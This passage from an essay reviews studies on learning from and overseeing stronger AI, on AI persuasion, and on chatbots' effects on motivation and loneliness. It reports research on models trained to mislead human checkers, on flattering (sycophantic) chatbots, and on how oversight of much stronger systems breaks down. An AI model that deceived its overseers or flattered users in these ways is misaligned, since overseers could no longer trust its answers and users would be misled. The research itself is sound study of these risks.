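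The players' comments suggest they learned something. One player accurately described AlphaZero's plan in another position and called part of it "not natural". But the scores measure only one of the kinds of understanding distinguished earlier, the ability to predict AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only loosely in words, and admit that it is not obvious what the examples of a single concept have in common.

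### A strategy that begins with losses

Something one champion learns may be lost when he retires. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether groups of ordinary people could preserve a machine's discovery after the machine was removed. Their 1,155 participants played a game on a network of points joined by links. Each player made ten moves, and each link either subtracted 50 points from the player's score or added 0, 100, 200 or 400.

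A player who always took the best link on offer could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. To reach the links worth 400, a player first had to take at least three losses of 50. Seven of those links minus three losses came to 2,650 points. People tend to avoid early losses, so Brinkmann and colleagues expected few of them to find this strategy.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, every player was human. In the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human. Each player in the later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which ones. They watched and copied the chosen player's moves on four networks before playing on new ones,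 so memorising a route would not have helped.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. All 15 of these populations learned the strategy, and nine still used it in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine play.

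Many participants could also explain their strategy. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30 to 50 per cent wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, while hardly anyone in the all-human populations did. But the mixed populations' lead shrank from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last.

The machines in this experiment were far from greater minds. Each was a small neural network that took about five minutes to train. Its main advantage was practice, since it could try a thousand networks in the time a person needed for six. This advantage is closest to Bostrom's superiority in speed. The strategy it discovered, accepting early losses to reach the large rewards, can be stated in one sentence.

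### Discoveries people can use but not absorb

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to change how people solve problems:

- It must be hard for people to discover, or they would have found it themselves.
- People must be able to learn it and pass it on.
- It must be visibly better than what they already do, so that they choose to copy it.

In a computer simulation, the researchers varied how hard a strategy was to discover and to pass on. Machines helped in the long run only when the strategy was hard to discover but not too hard to pass on, and only if learners copied the best player. When learners copied someone at random, the machines' discovery did not spread.

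Their example of a discovery that fails the second condition is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions, but according to Brinkmann and colleagues the program has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold. If they lost the program, they would keep the shapes it had already predicted but would be no better at predicting new ones. The unreadable proofs that OpenAI's model produced in 2026 are similar.

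This kind of dependence can arise even in a simple game. In pilot experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. A greater mind might make many discoveries that people could not learn, and people could become richer and healthier from them while understanding less and less of what they relied on.

The third condition would also be harder to meet outside the laboratory. The players saw one another's scores within minutes. If a greater mind proposed a new way to raise children, parents might need twenty years to see whether it worked, and by then they would disagree about what counted as a good result.

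### Human concepts inside a chess network

People would learn more easily from a machine that used concepts like theirs. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for six standard chess concepts in a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The concepts included control of the centre and the knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to drive away. The researchers trained simple detectors to tell from the network's internal numbers whether a position contained a given concept.

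In the early layers, the best detectors were right up to 85 per cent of the time. By the fifteenth of the 18 layers, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's representations shift from human-like to alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

The researchers also tested the detectors on Freestyle chess, the version with a shuffled back row. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 per cent with one kind of detector, and from 80 to 68 with another. They take this as evidence that the network had memorised familiar patterns rather than learned the general concept.

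The results do not quite show that the network thinks in an alien way. A late layer has to produce a move, so it may drop information that it no longer needs. A concept might also remain in a form that a simple detector cannot read. And networks can develop human concepts without human examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many of them in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game.

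The study still gives reason to be cautious about explanations. Someone could look at the early layers and correctly report that the network had represented a knight outpost, but the network might have chosen its move for a reason that formed in later layers and has no human name. Schut and colleagues found their new concepts in late layers too, where AlphaZero's games produced more varied patterns than human games did.

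### Judges who know less than the debaters

People who cannot learn what a stronger system knows may still be able to judge its answers. Much of the research on this tests debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed. Researchers often give the debaters an advantage by letting them read a story that the judge cannot see.

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University tested debate with human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent of the time after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent of the time after a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent.

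These are large gains, but the judges lacked only information. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed the quotations were genuine. A judge who saw the decisive sentence could understand it as well as the debaters did. If a greater mind were arguing, people might read the decisive sentence and not see why it mattered.

A 2024 study at Google DeepMind by Zachary Kenton and colleagues came closer to this situation by having weaker language models judge debates between stronger ones on several kinds of task. Debate was more reliable than a single adviser on all of them. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic problems, the results were mixed.

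People who already hold strong opinions are harder to help. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Overall, a debate between two AI advisers improved accuracy by about 10 per cent compared with a single adviser. The improvement was about 15 per cent for people with mainstream beliefs but only about 5 per cent for sceptics, though sceptics often started out less accurate.

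Explanations from a single system have a worse record. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that when an AI system explained its recommendations, people became more likely to accept them, whether or not the recommendations were right. Much depends on what the system was trained to do. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker program could check. People working under time pressure also became better at checking the solutions. When the researchers trained the model to write wrong solutions that the program would accept, people became worse at spotting the mistakes.

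### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied persuaders who had no opponent, unlike the AI advisers in those debates. In 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, language models or human persuaders argued for an assigned position, mostly on British political issues. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a machine. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic.

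| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. No human persuader in these political experiments did reliably better than the AI.

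Go players improved by studying a superhuman program, but the debaters could not copy the AI even though they could see exactly what it did. The AI's advantage seems to have been mainly speed. It wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In Brinkmann's terms, the AI's method was visibly better, but people could not learn it.

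The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. Their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

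Feeling convinced by a skilled persuader is therefore weak evidence that the persuader is right. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be true or false. A clumsy adviser convinces you 60 per cent of the time when he is right and 20 per cent when he is wrong, so if he convinces you, there is a 75 per cent chance that he is right. A brilliant adviser convinces you 95 per cent of the time when she is right and 90 per cent when she is wrong. If she convinces you, the chance that she is right is only about 51 per cent, though you may feel much surer than you did with the clumsy adviser.

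An honest adviser would not argue for things she knew to be false, but then your reason to believe her would be her honesty, and your feeling of being convinced would add little.

Training can produce this kind of adviser by accident. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied language models trained on human ratings, as most chatbots are. The training made the models better at convincing people without making them better at the tasks. After the training, people with only a few minutes to check the models' answers were more likely to accept wrong ones, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems.

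Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that making debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. In a debate, each side's persuasive skill can offset the other's, which can't happen with a single persuader. It is also easier to find good quotations for a true answer than for a false one.

Most of the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied were about policies, on which there may be no correct opinion, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But people living with a greater mind might talk to it every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

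### From a small gap to a vast one

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how much harder it gets to check a stronger system as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which a weaker model tried to oversee a stronger one, and gave the models Elo ratings, like those of chess players. They then estimated how often people could keep control of a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer if each trusted system helped to oversee a stronger one. The success rate was about 52 per cent for debate and between 9 and 14 per cent for the other three games, which involved bluffing, a hidden flaw in computer code and a simulated war. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

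The exact figures depend on the games and on the assumption that past trends continue. But whenever oversight happens in stages, one failure can spoil every stage after it. If each of twenty stages had a 95 per cent chance of success, all twenty would succeed only about 36 per cent of the time.

The failures in these experiments are probably a better guide to life with a greater mind than the successes. People who cannot tell when today's chatbots are wrong would be unlikely to do better with a far cleverer system that wanted to deceive them. But success against a slightly stronger system may depend on abilities that a much stronger one could get round. For example, catching a debater who misquotes a story does not teach a judge how to catch one who never makes that kind of mistake.

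People might be able to learn more from a greater mind than they can check, because it could be a far better teacher than AlphaZero, which didn't try to teach anyone. The grandmasters had limited time to study bare lines of play and couldn't ask why their own moves were worse. A mind that could answer such questions, notice what each player had misunderstood and choose the next example to address it might have taught them much more. But Schut and colleagues kept only ideas that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and gave them to some of the best players in the world. Their results therefore provide little evidence about ideas that need many intermediate steps, or about what everyone else could learn.

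## What do experiments and surveys say about motivation and human company?

Even people who could learn from a greater mind might lose interest in their own work, or in one another. Professional Go players have described losing interest in their work, but they are few and their work is unusual. Researchers have since run experiments with thousands of ordinary people using recent AI systems, and pollsters have asked what people expect.

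### Working alone again

In 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues published four experiments in *Scientific Reports* involving about 3,500 people. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review, according to Braun (2025) in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone.

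ChatGPT helped people write more engaging posts, longer reports and warmer emails on the first task, according to Dataconomy (2025). On the second task, they did no better than people who had never had help, and sometimes slightly worse. Braun reports that their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the task for its own sake, fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. An 11 per cent fall would lower an interest rating of 5 out of 7 to about 4.5.

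The researchers' explanation is that people feel disconnected from a task when they don't feel in charge of what they produce. That would explain boredom while using ChatGPT, but the boredom came afterwards, when participants worked alone and, as Dataconomy notes, felt more in control. A simpler explanation is that writing an email feels tedious just after watching a program write one in seconds. If so, the boredom might fade within a day, or it might never fade for people who always had the program available. The experiments covered only the next task, so we don't know which.

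How people fare when they work with AI seems to depend a lot on who does the interesting part. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of different ways to share writing work with AI, warns that people who play a passive role in the early creative stages can be less satisfied and produce worse work, and good writers may be affected most.

Research on students looks more encouraging. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation. This needn't contradict Wu's results. A good tutor teaches a student to do something new, whereas having ChatGPT write an email doesn't make someone better at writing emails. The students also still had AI help when researchers measured their motivation, while Wu's participants had just lost access to it.

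### Losing to a machine and losing to a person

Wu's participants had a helper, but in a 2019 study by Alap Kshirsagar, Guy Hoffman and colleagues, about 60 people competed against a robot for money at a tedious task. When the robot did better, people tried slightly less hard, liked it less and thought themselves less competent. The experiment didn't include human rivals, who might have discouraged people just as much.

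Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni compared machines with people in a 2019 series of studies about losing one's job. Participants preferred that other workers be replaced by a human rather than a robot, but they preferred a robot when they thought about losing their own jobs. They saw a robot as a greater threat than a human replacement to their economic future, but a smaller threat to their self-worth.

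This is probably because people judge themselves against other people. A runner may brood for years about losing to a neighbour but not mind that a bus is faster. If this is right, Kant exaggerated how jealous superior beings would make us. But most of these participants only imagined a loss, and a machine that talked, joked and had a name might also feel more like a rival than a bus does.

Working with a machine may also differ from working with a person. *From humans to AI* mentions an experiment in which people grew more confident and motivated about creative work after collaborating with a human, but not with an AI. In December 2025, Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei (2025) registered a direct test in *Human-AI interaction in the workplace*. Participants design a book cover with either another participant or ChatGPT, and the researchers compare their motivation. The experiment may run until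 the start of 2029.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

The best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness came from researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person at random to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic:

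- Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice, or spoke to a more expressive one.
- They talked about anything they liked, about a personal matter such as what they were most grateful for, or about an impersonal one such as how history shaped technology.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused both changes. The table gives three comparisons between participants, which are more useful than these averages.

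| | Voice instead of text | Personal topics instead of free choice | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Time with other people | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Lower | Lower | Higher |

The researchers chose at random who used a voice and who discussed personal topics, but participants decided how long to talk. The last column therefore shows only a correlation. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more without either causing the other.

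The other two columns are also less reliable than they look, because the estimates adjust for how long people talked, which depended on the condition (about 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text). Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias a comparison even in a randomised trial. The differences were tiny anyway, a few hundredths of a point on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and the advantages of voice faded among heavy users.

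The same doubt about cause applies to the longest study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities, for about a year. Those who kept using them for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, apparently because they spent less time with people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, and users chose how much to use the service.

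### A chatbot, a diary or a stranger

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and Uguralp, *Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) reports the most favourable results. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, and better than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much it would help. In another experiment, the companion reduced loneliness throughout a week, largely because it made people feel heard. Schoenberger quotes another scholar, who praised the work as the first rigorous evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

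It is less clear whether the relief lasts. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot made no difference to their loneliness or relationships. It doesn't seem to have been especially habit-forming either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up four weeks later found the word games had been more so.

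The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment by a team at the university in which 296 first-year students each spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' moods more than the journal did, but was no better at reducing loneliness.

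The chatbot also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of sympathetic words can't explain the result. UBC quotes Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, as saying that people get a lot from a chatbot but "never have the chance to give something back". The psychologist Nicholas Epley gave Fortune (2026) a different explanation, that talking to a chatbot does not make people feel known by another person.

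A few studies of robots fit Li's explanation. *Digital bridges to social connection*, a review of digital treatments for loneliness, combined two studies of robot cats and seals and found that the robots made older people in care homes less lonely. Two studies of robots that could hold a conversation showed no clear effect. A robot seal doesn't speak, but its owner can stroke it and look after it. However, these four studies were small and covered different groups, so they can't confirm the explanation, and other results conflict with it. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those who received an AI care robot became less lonely than those who did not. People with few visitors may benefit more from a machine than students who have many potential friends around them.

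If Li is right, greater ability would not make a machine better at relieving loneliness. A greater mind could express more sympathy than the chatbot did, but it would need even less from us. It might invent ways for people to help it, as parents let small children stir the cake mixture, but adults would probably notice that their help wasn't needed.

### Wanting more and liking less

People may become attached to a chatbot that does them no good. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked with a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal numbers. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to get close to people.

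In the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions, and felt less understood. About 23 per cent of participants wanted the chatbot more as they liked it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. The warmer versions made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health.

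Wanting something more while enjoying it less is not always a bad sign. Many married couples are less thrilled with each other after ten years but would find it much harder to part. Kirk and colleagues raise this comparison and reply that in a good relationship people come to feel better understood. Their participants had five-to-ten-minute conversations with a fairly small, already outdated model. A greater mind might remain interesting for far longer. If it did, people would have a better reason to be attached to it but would also find it harder to leave.

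### The effects of flattery

Chatbots often flatter their users. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied the effects in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal matters with one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them.

People who used the flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), even though they spent as much time with other people as before. People who used the neutral AI felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for those who used the flattering AI.

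In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people who complained about their friends to a flattering AI came away from a single conversation blaming the friends. Their own explanation is that being understood without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In another experiment, people who had just talked to the flattering AI expected that making a friend or relative understand them would take more effort.

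When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent still chose to continue with the flatterer, often because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A greater mind that gave people whatever they freely chose could therefore leave them less content with one another.

### Two weeks without AI

Unlike the other trials, which gave people an AI to talk to, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking AI away. The participants were 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. About half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

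People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people in person and felt more supported. They did not work longer hours, and their mood and general well-being did not change measurably. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again. By then, those who had gone two weeks without AI also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives, which had not been the case when the two weeks ended.

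Their written comments suggest a reason. Some had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. This supports the worry that if nobody needed to ask for help, fewer friendships would begin that way. But only 7.7 per cent of the comments mentioned turning to people for things the commenter would otherwise have got from AI, while 18.8 per cent described simply seeking more contact with others.

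There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so those who gave up AI for longer may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who relied on it most. About a quarter of the one-day group and a seventh of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey. Among those in the two-week group who finished, nearly one in five had broken the rules.

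A trial that takes AI away from one person at a time also can't show what happens when everyone has it. A woman who gives up ChatGPT can phone her sister with a question instead, but her sister still has ChatGPT and so has less reason to phone her. The trial might then bring back the woman's calls but not her sister's.

### What people expect

Many people expect AI to damage both creativity and relationships. In a survey conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults, recruited by random sampling, whether the increased use of AI in society would make people better or worse at several things (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

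Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center put a similar question to 301 technology experts, asking how a future with AI was "likely to affect" twelve human traits by 2035 (*Experts' views on being human in 2035*). The Benton Institute's *Being Human in 2035* dates the survey to between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025. The table compares some of the answers.

| Ability or trait | Who answered | Worse | Better |
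|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | US adults | 53% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | US adults | 50% | 5% |
| Solving problems | US adults | 38% | 29% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | Experts | 50% | 14% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | Experts | 39% | 18% |

(For the experts, "worse" means that they expected more negative change than positive.)

The experts expected mostly negative change in nine of the twelve traits. They were not a random sample, so the percentages describe only those who replied. But a companion poll of 1,005 American adults also found a gloomy outlook, according to The Center Square's *Impact by AI on 12 core human capacities worsens by 2035*.

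Younger people were the most pessimistic in Pew's survey, although they use AI more. Among adults under 30, 61 per cent expected people to become worse at thinking creatively and 58 per cent expected them to become worse at forming relationships, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over. Americans may also be unusually worried. *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Pew round-up reprinted by the credit-union regulators' body NASCUS, takes its American figures from the June 2025 survey and reports that concern about AI was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew had polled.

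### Comparing the fears with the trials

The surveys asked people what they fear, while the trials measured how existing systems affected volunteers over a few weeks. Their results on relationships broadly agree. Zhao's participants saw more of other people when they went without AI, and Ibrahim's enjoyed other people slightly less after three weeks of AI flattery. These effects were small, but the surveys counted how many people expected harm, not how much, so the half of the public who expect relationships to get worse could still be right.

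The evidence on creative thinking is harder to compare. Wu's participants lost interest in a task, which doesn't mean they became less able to do it. Go professionals have played better and more novel moves since they began studying with AI, though their openings have become more alike. These findings don't show that the 53 per cent are wrong, because few people study with AI as hard as Go professionals do.

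People's fears about AI differ most clearly from experimental results on the subject of companionship. Only 5 per cent of Americans expected AI to improve people's ability to form relationships, yet De Freitas and colleagues found that people underestimated how much comfort an AI companion would give them. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Li's team thought their chatbot might help as much as a stranger, but it didn't. People's worries are also a poor guide to their behaviour. They worry about AI's effect on friendship, but most of those who tried the flattering AI wanted to keep talking to it.

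Nobody in these studies was living with a greater mind, and what such a mind wanted could matter more than its ability. The chatbots answered whenever people asked, but a greater mind that cared about human friendship could read Zhao and colleagues, decline to give out recipes and suggest asking the neighbour. The neighbour would still know that the mind had the recipe. No trial has tested whether asking for help brings people together when both people know the request was unnecessary.
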